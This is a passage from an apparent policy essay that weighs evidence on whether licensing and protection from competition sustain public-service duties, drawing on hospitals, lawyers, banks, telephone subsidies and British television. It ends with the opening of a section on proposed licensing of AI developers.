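The wider research on licensing is large but of limited help here, because studies of quality usually start from what the customer receives. OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024), a survey prepared for competition officials, reports concern that licensing can raise prices and harm competition without a matching benefit to safety or consumers, and describes the link between regulation and quality as not clear-cut. These findings give good reason to doubt that stricter licensing gets paying customers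 better work, but they have much less bearing on apprentices, remote villages or the weaker party to a contract.

Short follow-up is also a problem, and it is worse in the Dutch study than the dates suggest. The government had sent the notary bill to Parliament in 1994, so the notaries whom Nahuis and Noailly observed in 1995 already knew that fixed fees might end, and some may have begun to take less care. The follow-up was in 2003, the year property fees were fully deregulated. The study tracked 734 notaries who were already in practice in 1995, so it left out everyone who entered under the new Act. The 734 had trained and built their careers under the old rules. If habit kept their deeds accurate, a study of notaries who entered later could have a different result.

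## Statistical studies and surveys of unpaid service

Few professions have been through a reform as easy to study as the Dutch notaries', but researchers can compare the thousands of hospitals in the United States, some of which face far more competition than others. Several states require hospitals to report what they spend on patients who cannot pay, and economists have used these records to test whether hospitals with more market power provide more free care. For doctors and lawyers, the evidence comes mostly from surveys in which they report their own unpaid work.

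*Hospital Competition and Charity Care* (Garmon 2006) cites an estimate that charity made up 64 per cent of the care that uninsured Americans received between 1996 and 2000. The law requires hospitals to stabilise emergency patients, but much of the other charity care is at the discretion of hospitals, which set their own list prices and decide whom to excuse from paying them.

### Price pressure in California

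Until the early 1980s, Californian insurers mostly paid whichever hospital a patient chose. The law then changed to let them send patients only to hospitals that offered a discount. A hospital with several rivals nearby had to offer one or lose the patients, while a hospital with no rivals nearby could refuse.

*The Effect of Competitive Pressure on Charity* (Jonathan Gruber, 1994) compared how California hospitals with more competitors and those with fewer changed between 1984 and 1988. Anything that affected the whole state equally, such as a cut in a state programme, would not produce a difference between the two groups. Hospitals with more competitors lost private revenue and profit relative to the others, and cut back more on care for the uninsured. This is what should happen if rent from insured patients had been paying for the free care. The main weakness is that competing hospitals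 are mostly in cities, so anything that hit cities harder in those years could be mistaken for an effect of competition.

Garmon points out that Gruber measured changes in free care and did not report which markets ended up with more of it. If free care fell from 6 to 5 per cent of hospital spending in competitive markets and stayed at 4 per cent elsewhere, competition would have reduced it, yet the competitive markets would still provide more. A table in another Californian study from the period, by Joyce Mann and colleagues, suggests this pattern.

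A later study by the same group found that hospitals in competitive markets gave more uncompensated care for their size. But they gave less where health maintenance organisations, insurers that limit members to chosen hospitals, had a larger market share, especially where hospitals competed most. Mas, in *The Effect of Managed Care on Hospitals' Provision of Charity Care*, also reports that insurers' pressure on prices harmed charity care. The harm seems to come from insurers bargaining hard over prices, with competition between hospitals mattering mainly because it lets insurers take their business elsewhere.

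### Mergers in Florida and Texas

If competition reduces charity by reducing rent, a merger that raises rent should increase charity. Garmon, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, tested this with records from Florida and Texas for 1999 and 2002. Between those years, 37 hospitals in the two states joined or left a hospital system, and the federal authorities challenged no hospital mergers.

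He measured concentration with an index that adds up the squared market shares of the hospitals treating each group of patients. A monopoly scores 1 and four equal hospitals score 0.25. Because a hospital's prices affect its share, he kept patients' choices as they were in 1999 and changed only the ownership of hospitals. He then compared the change in each hospital's index with the change in its free care, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between hospitals, such as being on a bus route.

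None of Garmon's 32 sets of estimates supported the idea that market power helps hospitals fund charity care. In Texas, for-profit hospitals that gained market power gave less free care, and both for-profit and nonprofit hospitals that gained it charged uninsured patients more. The published version of his study (Garmon 2009) reached the same conclusion.

The estimates are not precise, however. For Florida's 55 non-profit hospitals, one estimate is that a 10 per cent rise in concentration went with about 6 per cent more uncompensated inpatient care, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 per cent to a rise of about 24 per cent. That range could include a sizeable cross-subsidy. In Texas, a 10 per cent rise in concentration went with a rise of between 37 and 54 per cent in what uninsured patients paid. An effect that large is hard to take at face value, so I would trust its direction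 more than its size.

Garmon suggests that market power has two opposing effects. A hospital with market power can afford more charity, but an uninsured patient with fewer hospitals to choose from is less likely to get a discount. More specialist hospitals had opened in Texas than in any other state, and these often take the best-insured patients, a practice known as cream-skimming. He speculates that this had already removed the profits that would have paid for charity, leaving only the second effect. He proposed comparing general hospitals that had a new specialist rival nearby with those that did not, which would directly test the functionalist bargain.

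### Non-profit hospitals with market power

Most American hospitals are non-profit and pay no income or property tax, supposedly because they serve the community. Some have also asked courts for leniency in competition cases. In the 1990s a federal court let the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, merge, partly because it expected non-profit owners not to raise prices. Most later studies found that non-profit hospitals raise prices when they can.

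Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, found no sign that non-profit hospitals gave more free care than for-profits did as their markets became more concentrated. They followed the same Californian hospitals from 2001 to 2011 to test an argument a merging hospital could make, that it will raise prices and spend the money on the poor. Penn LDI's *Nonprofit Hospitals and Antitrust* reports the same conclusion from the version of the paper later published in *Economic Inquiry*.

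That is weaker evidence about the functionalist bargain than it seems, because the bargain predicts that protected hospitals give more than unprotected ones, whoever owns them. The results on that prediction are mixed. In many of the estimates, hospitals in more concentrated markets did treat more uninsured inpatients, for-profits included. Capps and colleagues doubt that generosity explains this. When a hospital closes, its uninsured patients have to go elsewhere, so each remaining hospital treats more of them even if the total has not grown.

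At the hospitals in the study that had gained the most market power, the average travel time for privately insured patients rose from about 20.5 minutes in 2001 to 24 minutes in 2007, while for uninsured patients it stayed at 23.5 minutes. These hospitals were drawing privately insured patients from further away, but not uninsured patients.

Estimates of free care depend heavily on how researchers value it. Hospitals record it at list prices, which hardly anyone pays. Suppose a hospital performs one free operation that costs it $4,000 and has a list price of $10,000. If it raises the list price to $15,000, its reported charity care rises by 50%, although it still treats one patient at the same cost. In California, reported charity care and bad debt more than tripled between 2001 and 2011, while the volume of inpatient care for the uninsured, weighted by how costly each condition is to treat,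 grew by only 50%.

Garmon dealt with this by multiplying list prices by each hospital's ratio of costs to charges, which would bring the example back to $4,000. But a hospital that spends its economic rent on higher salaries has higher costs, so the corrected figure can rise even if the hospital provides no more care. Counting treatments avoids both problems, but the Californian count leaves out patients who did not stay overnight.

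### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What changed | Measure of free care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber | Insurers began to bargain, California, 1980s | Uncompensated care | Fell more where hospitals had rivals |
| Garmon | Mergers and divestitures, Florida and Texas, 1999–2002 | Charity and bad debt at estimated cost | Little change, except a fall at Texan for-profits that gained power |
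| Capps and colleagues | Concentration, California, 2001–2011 | Dollars, and volume of inpatient care | Non-profits no more responsive than for-profits |

The studies differ in period, measure and the direction of the change. Gruber studied hospitals that were losing rent, while the later studies mostly examine what hospitals do with more of it. A hospital that barely breaks even has to cut something when its income falls, but nothing forces it to spend extra income on the poor. In Garmon's model, market power leads to more charity only if the hospital wants to serve more people but lacks the money to do so.

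Tradeoffs' *How Charitable Are Nonprofit Hospitals* (2023) describes a study that fits this reading. From 2012 to 2019, non-profit hospitals' average profits rose by $16 million, while their charity care fell by an average of $300,000 per hospital. Part of the fall probably reflects less need, since many states extended public insurance to more poor people from 2014. The study also left out other community spending. Even so, most of the extra profit evidently went into cash reserves, which grew along with profits.

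So Gruber's result and the later ones can both be right. Gruber's is more relevant to a profession facing new entrants, because entry takes rent away. The merger studies give little reason to think that restoring the profession's protection would restore the service.

Hospitals have since gained much more market power, which they could use to fund free care. In 2024, one or two health systems controlled the whole market for inpatient care in nearly half of American metropolitan areas, according to Godwin, Levinson and Neuman (2026), in *One or Two Health Systems Controlled the Entire Market*. Little research has examined how this has affected poor patients. In a thesis on mergers between 2016 and 2021, Mariluz found that for-profit hospitals treated more uninsured and charity patients after merging, while non-profits treated more patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the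 poor. Defenders of non-profits would expect nearly the reverse, though a hospital's mix of patients can change for many reasons. A recent study, *Hospital Mergers, Hospital Choice, and Care Quality for Pregnant Enrollees in Medicaid*, notes a reason for pessimism: once a merger raises the prices that private insurers pay, privately insured patients become more attractive, and a hospital may rearrange its services to suit them.

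### When the obligation expires

The Hill-Burton Act of 1946 accidentally created a cleaner test of what sustains free care, because a legal duty ended while the market was left alone. Under the Act, the federal government gave $6 billion to more than 3,500 hospitals, which in return had to provide free and reduced-price care to uninsured patients for 20 years (Moran 2024, *Hospital Charity Care & The Hill-Burton Act*). These obligations then expired at different times.

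In *Public vs. Private Provision of Charity Care?* (2010), Douglas Almond, Janet Currie and Emilia Simeonova studied births in Florida as private hospitals' obligations to provide charity care expired. The hospitals quickly took fewer charity patients, and the women went to public hospitals instead. While the obligation lasted, the private hospitals had met it partly by choosing the least risky pregnancies. Years of practice had apparently not created a habit that outlasted the legal duty. The hospitals' competitors had not changed, so the law seems to have been the main reason they had taken charity patients.

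Illinois attached a duty to provide charity care to hospitals' tax exemption, a privilege with no end date. In 2010 its Supreme Court ruled that a hospital in Urbana did not qualify for the exemption, as Capps and colleagues recount. Only 302 of the hospital's roughly 110,000 inpatient and outpatient admissions had involved charity, and the charges it waived came to far less than the tax it stood to save. The threat of losing a tax exemption, like the threat of exclusion from Medicare, does not depend on keeping rivals out.

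Hospitals also respond to how much charity care others provide. *Charity care* (Clement, White and Valdmanis, 2002) found that for-profit hospitals in California provided less where non-profits in the same market provided more. *Safety Net Crowd-Out* (Moran, 2024) found that non-profit hospitals spent 9 per cent less on charity care when the number of publicly funded health centres per head was higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas. This lower spending does not show that the hospitals' sense of duty had weakened if patients simply moved to the new centres.

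Government hospitals provide much of the care for uninsured patients in any case. In the Californian data, they had 16 per cent of the beds and provided 34 per cent of the inpatient care for the uninsured, while non-profits had 65 per cent of the beds and provided 55 per cent.

### Doctors who treat patients for free

The Center for Studying Health System Change, a research group in Washington, repeatedly asked thousands of American doctors how many hours they had spent in the past month treating patients free or at a reduced fee because the patient was short of money. *A Growing Hole in the Safety Net* (Peter Cunningham and Jessica May, 2006) reported that the share who had provided any such care fell from 76 per cent in 1996–97 to 72 per cent in 2000–01 and 68 per cent in 2004–05. The number of uninsured people was growing, so a lack of patients cannot explain the decline.

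One of the two reasons Cunningham and May suggested was financial pressure, which is the rent explanation. Doctors' average income fell by about 7 per cent after inflation between 1995 and 2003. An earlier article by Cunningham and colleagues, *Managed Care and Physicians' Provision of Charity Care* (1999), had found that doctors who relied almost entirely on managed care gave less free treatment, as did doctors in areas where managed care was common, even if they had little to do with it themselves. This resembles Gruber's result for hospitals. But charity care fell among doctors at most levels of practice income, including those who could best afford it.

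The other reason was that fewer doctors owned their practices. An owner can waive a fee without asking anyone, but an employee may have to persuade a billing department. Charity care can therefore decline even when doctors care as much as before and work for an employer richer than they ever were. This resembles Freidson's later worry that professionals would lose their independence before they lost their privileges.

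If ownership matters, the decline has probably continued. Whaley (2025) told Congress that the share of doctors working for a hospital or health system had roughly doubled since 2010, to over half. The center closed in 2013, before most of that shift. Its 2008 survey put the share of doctors giving charity care at about 59 per cent, but some of the drop may come from the switch from telephone to post.

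These measures are also rough. A doctor who cuts free work from twenty hours a month to one still counts as giving charity care. The question excluded bills that patients had failed to pay, which many of the hospital studies include, but a busy doctor may not remember which care was given free and which was billed but never paid for.

### Lawyers' hours and motives

In *Lawyers' Pro Bono Service and American-Style Civil Legal Assistance* (2007), Rebecca Sandefur compared how many lawyers in each state took part in organised programmes of free civil work. Participation varied with conditions in the market for paid legal work and with how the profession was organised. A tenant's chance of free help therefore depended partly on the market for paid legal work in her state.

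A strong market for legal work could either increase or reduce the free work lawyers do. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour gives up $15,000 if she spends 50 hours on free cases that she could have spent on paying clients. In a bad year, when she has no paying work to fill those hours, the same cases cost her almost nothing, though she may feel less able to afford them. Because prosperity raises both a lawyer's income and the value of her time, a link between free work and the market is weak evidence about rent. Comparing states also makes it hard to separate the effect of money from that of organisation, since a prosperous bar can pay staff to find volunteers and match them with clients.

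*Supporting Justice* (2018), an American Bar Association survey, collected answers from more than 47,000 lawyers in 24 states. They reported an average of 36.9 hours of free work in 2016, but almost half had done none, so those who did any averaged about 71 hours. One in five reached the 50 hours that the profession's model rule recommends.

The surveys are a poor guide to trends in free work. Earlier reports in the series gave averages of roughly 39 hours for 2004, 41 for 2008 and 56 for 2011. Lawyers are unlikely to have increased their free work by a third in three years and then cut it by a third in the next five. Changes in the questions and in who answered are a more likely explanation. Lawyers who do free work are probably also more willing to answer a survey about it. The series also starts 27 years after *Bates* ended the ban on advertising, so it cannot show whether price competition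 reduced free work.

In surveys, lawyers rarely give money as a reason for doing unpaid work. Deborah Rhode (2005), in *Pro Bono in Principle and in Practice*, surveyed about 3,000 lawyers, who mostly named personal satisfaction and a sense of professional obligation. These answers are flattering, and the lawyers may also have had other reasons. But only about a quarter said that their employer counted unpaid work fully towards the hours they were expected to bill. The rest could lose free time or harm their career prospects by doing it, and a fair number did it anyway, which is some evidence that the norm of unpaid service is real.

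The professional norm is not the only influence on lawyers' unpaid work. In *The Meaning of Pro Bono*, Robert Granfield (2007) surveyed several hundred lawyers and found that their reasons for doing free work, and even what they counted as free work, varied with where they practised. A young lawyer in a large firm may take a free case to gain courtroom experience. A lawyer working alone may realise halfway through a divorce that the client will never be able to pay, and decide to continue anyway. If training alone shaped how lawyers approached free work, their workplace should matter much less.

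Granfield also found, in *Institutionalizing Public Service in Law School* (2007), that lawyers whose law schools had made them do free work did no more of it once in practice than other lawyers. New York's requirement of 50 hours before admission may therefore produce few hours beyond those 50.

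## Licensed companies: banks, telephone networks and broadcasters

A licence to develop advanced AI would mostly bind companies, which differ from barristers and notaries in ways that affect their duties. A company takes no professional oath, and it can replace a manager who gives up profit for reasons of conscience. It answers to shareholders who may know little about its public duties. It may also own other businesses, which could support the licensed one with their profits or have interests that conflict with it. But a regulator can inspect a few dozen companies more easily than a hundred thousand practitioners, and can order a company to hold reserves or run a loss-making service.

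Governments have long licensed companies on such terms. American banks, American telephone companies and British commercial television were all protected from rivals and had duties to the public, and all lost much of that protection from the 1970s onwards. Banking offers the best evidence on whether a valuable licence makes its holder careful. The telephone industry shows what can happen to a public service when competition removes the profits that paid for it, and British television shows how long a government can keep granting privileges in return for a public duty.

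### Bank charters and careful lending

A bank owes care to people who are not its customers. Since the 1930s the American government has insured deposits, so savers have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money. The bank's shareholders keep the profit if risky loans pay off, but if the loans fail badly enough, the insurance fund bears much of the loss and taxpayers may have to rescue the fund. Until the 1990s the fund charged every bank the same rate, however risky its loans were.

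Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why this system had worked for most of fifty years and then run into trouble in the early 1980s. He argued that banks used to have more to lose. States had kept out banks from other states, and federal rules had capped the interest that banks could pay depositors. These limits on competition made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, valuable. As competition grew, charters lost value and banks had less reason to avoid risk.

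Keeley estimated charter value by comparing what investors thought a bank was worth with its value on the books. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $95 million of debts, mostly deposits, which leaves $5 million for shareholders. If the stock market values the shares at $8 million, part of the extra $3 million is probably the value of protected future profits.

Keeley (1988), a working paper, used data on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Their market values fell sharply relative to their book values in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Banks with higher market values held more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do. They also paid less interest on large deposits that the government did not insure. Those depositors would lose money if the bank failed, so they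 evidently thought these banks were safer.

The forfeiture condition predicts this, but there are other explanations. A well-run bank would have both a high share price and a low risk of failure, even if its charter were worth nothing. The 1970s also brought high inflation and unstable interest rates, which hurt banks whether or not they had new rivals.

### Why capital rules may not be enough

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), modelled how competition could lead a bank to gamble. The bank chooses between prudent loans and a gamble with a lower average return but a higher payoff if it succeeds. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank.

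Suppose a bank takes $100 in deposits and has no capital of its own. Prudent loans return $108 for certain. A gamble returns $112 four times in five and $60 otherwise, or about $102 on average. If depositors receive 4 per cent, prudent lending earns the bank $4 a year. The gamble earns it $8 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, an average of $6.40. Gambling therefore adds $2.40 to this year's expected profit, but it carries a one-in-five chance of losing the charter, which is worth $40 if the bank would otherwise earn $4 every year and the discount rate is 10 per cent.

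| Interest paid to depositors | Yearly profit from prudent loans | Extra profit from gambling | Expected loss of charter value | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.00 | $2.40 | $8.00 | Lends prudently |
| 6% | $2.00 | $2.80 | $4.00 | Lends prudently |
| 7% | $1.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | Gambles |

In this example, competition for deposits reduces the charter's value and makes gambling relatively more profitable, because a bank whose gamble fails does not pay the higher interest.

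Regulators usually respond by requiring more capital, which puts more of the shareholders' own money at risk. If the bank pays 7 per cent on deposits, and its shareholders could earn 12 per cent elsewhere, about $10 of capital for every $100 of deposits would make the bank prudent again. But that capital earns only 8 per cent in prudent loans, so holding it costs shareholders 40 cents a year. This lowers the value of the charter from $10 to $6, leaving shareholders with less future profit to lose if the bank fails.

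Hellmann and colleagues argued that regulators would need to require even more capital than this, because banks choose their own deposit rates. A bank that is indifferent between prudence and gambling could offer slightly more interest, attract deposits from its rivals, and gamble with the larger sum. The researchers proposed combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. In the example, a 6 per cent ceiling would keep the bank prudent without any capital, but savers would lose a percentage point of interest. Repullo later re-examined the model and found that capital requirements alone could keep banks prudent, although savers would again earn less.

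The United States had tried such ceilings, but competition from outside the banks undermined them. According to a 1981 article in the Cato Institute's archive, banks had a legal monopoly on cheque accounts in 1933, when Congress set the interest on those accounts at zero, so no other firm could offer savers more. When market interest rates rose in the late 1960s and 1970s, other firms could profit by creating substitutes. Money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and often let customers write cheques, grew from about $11 billion at the end of 1978 to more than $180 billion three years later. Congress had voted in 1980 to phase out the ceilings. By keeping up banks' profits, the ceilings had also increased the reward for doing similar business without a bank charter. This weakness may matter for AI, since at least one proposal for licensing developers is modelled on the bank charter.

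### Evidence that competition can make banks safer

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed" and described ways in which banks could become riskier as their markets became more concentrated. One is that higher loan rates can lead borrowers to take more risk. A shopkeeper who pays 7 per cent on a loan can perhaps cover it from a safe, modest business. If the only bank in town charges 12 per cent, she has to try something riskier or leave the borrowing to people who will. Competition between banks lowers loan rates and so may make borrowers safer, even as it reduces the value of a bank's charter.

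In another model, from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition can lead a bank to choose safer loans and still make it more likely to fail. Shrinking profit margins bring the bank closer to failure, so it may lend more carefully, but they also leave it with less profit to absorb the remaining losses. An inspector who looked only at the loans would think that competition had made the bank safer. The same could happen with other duties if a struggling company takes more care but no longer has the money to recover from a mistake.

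Carletti and Hartmann surveyed the research for a 2001 conference and concluded that competition and stability do not generally conflict. The lifting of limits on American banks' expansion gives that view some support. *The Benefits of Branching*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that loan losses and operating costs fell sharply after states let banks open more branches, and that borrowers got most of the savings through lower interest rates. It cites earlier research suggesting that the old limits had produced small banks that depended too heavily on one area. A bank in a farming county, for example, might be safe from competitors but fail after a bad harvest. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that competition from deregulation led banks to aim for more capital, whereas Keeley had hypothesised that it led them to hold less.

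*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) provides the best recent evidence for the charter-value view. It covers 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995. States had started to admit one another's banks in 1982, in a fairly chaotic order. Banks tend to expand to places near their headquarters, so when California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those further north. The researchers could therefore compare banks in the same state and year, which rules out statewide causes such as a recession.

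They estimated that a bank's share price became about 48 per cent more volatile when the competition it faced rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Losses on the shares' worst days rose by a similar amount. Profits and charter values fell, and banks earned more of their income from activities other than lending. They also lent more to new customers, whom they knew less well. The journal version, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), reports the same pattern.

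Share prices can be volatile for reasons other than reckless lending. The new laws let outside banks buy local ones, so speculation about takeovers could have moved share prices most where the likely buyers were closest. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant effect with simpler measures, such as whether a state had admitted any outside banks, and they see this as a reason to prefer their finer measure. That is reasonable, but the result then depends heavily on whether distance is a good measure of competition.

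Loan losses can fall because efficient banks replace bad ones, even while each surviving bank has less profit to protect. The effect Keeley proposed is probably real, but other effects of competition can outweigh it.

### Inspection and capital after the savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations (thrifts) took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers at fixed rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989) identifies the jump in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 as the catalyst for their troubles. Thrifts had to pay savers more than they earned on old mortgages, so many became insolvent without having made a reckless loan. Regulators let many of the insolvent thrifts stay open. These thrifts had no licence value left to protect, and some gambled with insured deposits in the hope of recovering. By early 1989 the fund that insured thrift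 deposits was insolvent by about $90 billion.

Competition for deposits made the thrifts' position worse, but the rise in interest rates would have hurt them anyway. The crisis is better evidence of what happens when an authority will not withdraw licences than of the effects of competition.

In August 1989 Congress passed a law that raised capital requirements and gave regulators more power to restrict risky activities and close insolvent thrifts quickly, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *FIRREA and Deposit Insurance Reform* (1989) describes. The law committed $159 billion of taxpayers' money to the clean-up, according to Thomson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Bank regulators had already begun to raise capital requirements as failures increased, the San Francisco Fed's *Regulating Bank Capital* (1987) reported. A 1991 law required them to intervene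 earlier as a bank's capital fell, and linked the price of deposit insurance to risk.

Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, examined what happened next, using data from 1986 to 2003. In the earlier years, banks with more valuable charters took clearly less risk. Later the link weakened, even though charters had become more valuable on average. They thought that higher capital and closer supervision had partly replaced charter value as a limit on risk-taking. If so, capital and supervision can make up for the loss of some of the caution that rent once encouraged.

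However, banks did not become poor after states opened their borders. The ten largest banking companies increased their share of the industry's assets from 35 per cent in 1992 to 61 per cent in 2004, mostly through mergers. The period therefore provides little evidence about whether supervision could restrain banks whose charters were nearly worthless. The data also end five years before the crisis of 2008, when the government rescued large banks that had met their capital requirements. Those banks' charters were valuable, but managers who expect a rescue have less reason to fear losing their bank's charter.

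These methods are expensive. Capital requirements tie up money that shareholders could use elsewhere, and supervision needs a permanent staff who understand the business. When supervision fails, the public may have to pay as well. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses from the savings and loan crisis at $180 billion, or 3.2 per cent of a year's national output.

### Long-distance calls that paid for local lines

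The Communications Act of 1934 directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make telephone and radio service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States" (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, 2025). Serving everyone was expensive, because a line might run for miles to reach one farm.

Until 1984, AT&T owned nearly all of the long-distance network and most of the local telephone companies. Regulators kept the price of a home line low and let the company charge businesses and long-distance callers well above cost. They did much of this through an accounting rule that divided the cost of local lines between local and long-distance service. The wire between a house and the local exchange costs the same however many calls it carries, so regulators had to decide how much of that cost long-distance callers should pay. By the early 1980s,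 interstate calls made up about 8 per cent of local line use, but regulators assigned them about a quarter of the lines' fixed cost.

In 1969 the FCC allowed MCI, a small company, to offer private business lines between Chicago and St Louis by microwave radio. AT&T averaged its prices across the country, so it charged far more than cost on busy routes like this one, and it accused MCI of cream-skimming. MCI later began selling ordinary long-distance calls, which the FCC tried to stop, but a federal appeals court ruled for MCI in 1977.

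MCI's calls still began and ended on local lines. Under an agreement that took effect in 1979, MCI at first paid only about a third as much as AT&T towards the cost of those lines. The lower rate partly compensated MCI for inferior connections, which required its customers to dial many extra digits. But part of MCI's price advantage came from avoiding the subsidy, which would have shrunk as callers moved to MCI.

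Regulators responded by moving the charge. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, long-distance companies paid the local companies for access to their lines. From 1985 households also paid a monthly fee towards their own line, starting at $1 and reaching $3.50 in 1989. The share of households with a telephone rose from 91.4 per cent in late 1983 to nearly 94 per cent in the mid-1990s, although critics had predicted that poor families would give up their telephones.

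Jerry Hausman, Timothy Tardiff and Alexander Belinfante (1993), in *The Effects of the Breakup of AT&T on Telephone Penetration in the United States*, found that cheaper long-distance calls had helped to increase the number of households with a telephone, and that the fee had discouraged few households from having one. The old subsidy had made a line cheap but long-distance calls expensive, and many people want a telephone partly to call relatives far away. New discounts for poor households also helped. Some remote places may have lost telephones even as the national average rose. Still, much of the cross-subsidy seems to have gone to people who would have kept their telephones without it.

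### The universal service levy

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 also opened local telephone service to competition, and it required the FCC to replace hidden subsidies with explicit ones, paid for by every company that carries calls between states. An entrant could no longer gain an advantage by avoiding the charge. A levy on every property transfer would protect the law office's family cases in the same way. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court upholds FCC’s Universal Service Fund authority* (2025) puts the resulting Universal Service Fund at more than $8 billion. The fund supports service for schools, hospitals and libraries in poor and rural areas and for millions of low-income people, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025).

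The main problem is that the revenue subject to the levy is shrinking. The levy is a percentage of companies' income from interstate and international telephone service, and most companies add it to their customers' bills. The rate rose from about 6 per cent in 2000 to about 36 per cent in mid-2025. The fund only roughly doubled over that period, so most of the increase came from the fall in revenue. Customers now spend much less on long-distance calls and much more on broadband, which is largely exempt from the levy even though the fund helps to pay for it. At 36 per cent, raising $8 billion takes about $22 billion of revenue. Each rate increase gives customers another reason to switch to services that are exempt.

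A guaranteed subsidy also gives companies less reason to save money. In 2011 the FCC decided to cap support at $250 a month per rural line, because some companies had been getting more than that. A family that had to pay the full cost of such a line would probably have chosen a satellite telephone.

Consumers' Research, a conservative non-profit, argued that Congress had unlawfully given the FCC power over the levy and that the FCC had passed this power to a private company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025) reports that panels in three appeals courts rejected the challenge before the full Fifth Circuit accepted it by nine votes to seven. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six to three in June 2025. The majority held that Congress had limited the FCC enough by telling it to collect "sufficient" contributions, a word that sets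 a maximum as well as a minimum. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) reports that the private company could advise on the rate, but the FCC made the decisions.

The three dissenting justices regarded the levy as a tax, and Hogan Lovells, another law firm, thought the fund remained politically vulnerable even after the Court upheld it. AT&T's hidden subsidy had expanded for decades without a vote on its size. An explicit levy is fairer to competitors and easier to examine, but its visibility also makes it easier to attack. The Court's decision also left the FCC or Congress to fix the shrinking revenue base.

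### British television licences

Britain gave its commercial broadcasters privileges in exchange for public-service duties. ITV, which broadcasting law calls Channel 3, began in 1955 as a set of regional companies. The airwaves had room for only a few channels, so each company had a monopoly on television advertising in its region. Roy Thomson, who won the licence for central Scotland, compared it to permission to print money. Each company had to provide news, regional programmes and other material that advertisers would not otherwise have supported.

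From 1964 the government taxed ITV's advertising income, and in 1991 the regulator auctioned the licences among companies whose programme plans had passed a quality test. Carlton won the weekday licence for London with a bid of £43 million a year. Central, which had no rival bidder, kept the Midlands licence for £2,000. Bidders knew what duties came with a licence, so a competitive bid was an estimate of the value of its privileges minus the cost of its duties. An auction with only one bidder, like Central's, is a poor measure of that value.

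Then the number of channels grew, first through satellite and cable and later through digital broadcasting. When a licence holder asked for new terms, the law required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to estimate what the licence would sell for in a new auction. In 2005 Ofcom cut ITV's payments by more than £100 million a year. For the licences that began in 2015, it set a nominal payment of £10,000 a year each. This implies that the privileges had become worth little more than the duties cost, although the payments were based on Ofcom's estimates of a hypothetical auction.

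ITV had meanwhile asked for its public-service duties to be reduced, and its executives had said that it might give its licences back. The threat was credible because ITV could have kept broadcasting on satellite and cable without the duties. In 2009 Ofcom let it cut its separate regional news programmes from 17 to 9 and its other regional programmes in England to 15 minutes a week. The licences had almost stopped being worth the duties attached to them, and Ofcom kept them worthwhile by reducing the cost of those duties.

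The Communications Act 2003 kept fixed quotas for news but removed those for children's programmes. Ofcom later calculated that spending on new British children's programmes by commercial broadcasters with public service duties fell from £59 million in 2003 to £3 million in 2013. Restrictions on advertising unhealthy food to children explain some of that fall. But the same companies, facing the same competition for viewers, continued to make news, which still had quotas, while they largely stopped making new children's programmes. This comparison is useful because it holds the owners and the market constant, which was possible in few of the studies of professions.

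### Prominence in place of spectrum

After the switch to digital television was completed in 2012, Channel 3 still had reserved space on a broadcast network that reached nearly every home, and the third position in channel lists. The Media Act 2024 added a privilege by requiring the makers of popular smart televisions and streaming devices to make public service broadcasters' apps easy to find. The Channel 3 companies accepted new ten-year licences from January 2025, so they evidently still thought the privileges were worth the public-service duties.

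In *Transmission Critical*, its July 2025 review of public service media, Ofcom warned that broadcasters' public service programmes were at risk as audiences moved to online platforms, especially YouTube. Ofcom wanted these platforms to give public service programmes a prominent place on fair commercial terms, and recommended that the government legislate if they did not agree. It also called for stable public funding, which suggests it doubted that prominence alone would be enough.

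Privileges appeal to ministers because they cost the government little cash, though it does give up licence payments. Other people bear the rest of the burden. No rival can have the third place in a channel list if ITV has it, and if YouTube must recommend an ITV news report, it has less room for an independent film-maker whom the viewer might have preferred.

It is also unclear how much prominence on YouTube would be worth. When Britain had four channels, a viewer who disliked the news could switch to one of the other three or turn the television off, but someone scrolling through YouTube can skip the same report in a second. Ofcom can require ITV to make the report, but the report's value to ITV would then depend on advertising terms negotiated with YouTube, which has no duty to make regional news.

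## Licences proposed and applied to AI developers

In December 2026 no American law required a company to hold a licence before it trained or released an AI model. But that summer the government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Members of Congress have since proposed several forms of compulsory approval. Most of these proposals would give a developer only permission to operate in return for its duties, whereas in the functionalist bargain protection from rivals helps pay for public service.

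### Approval without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The order directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, MeriTalk reported. It stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

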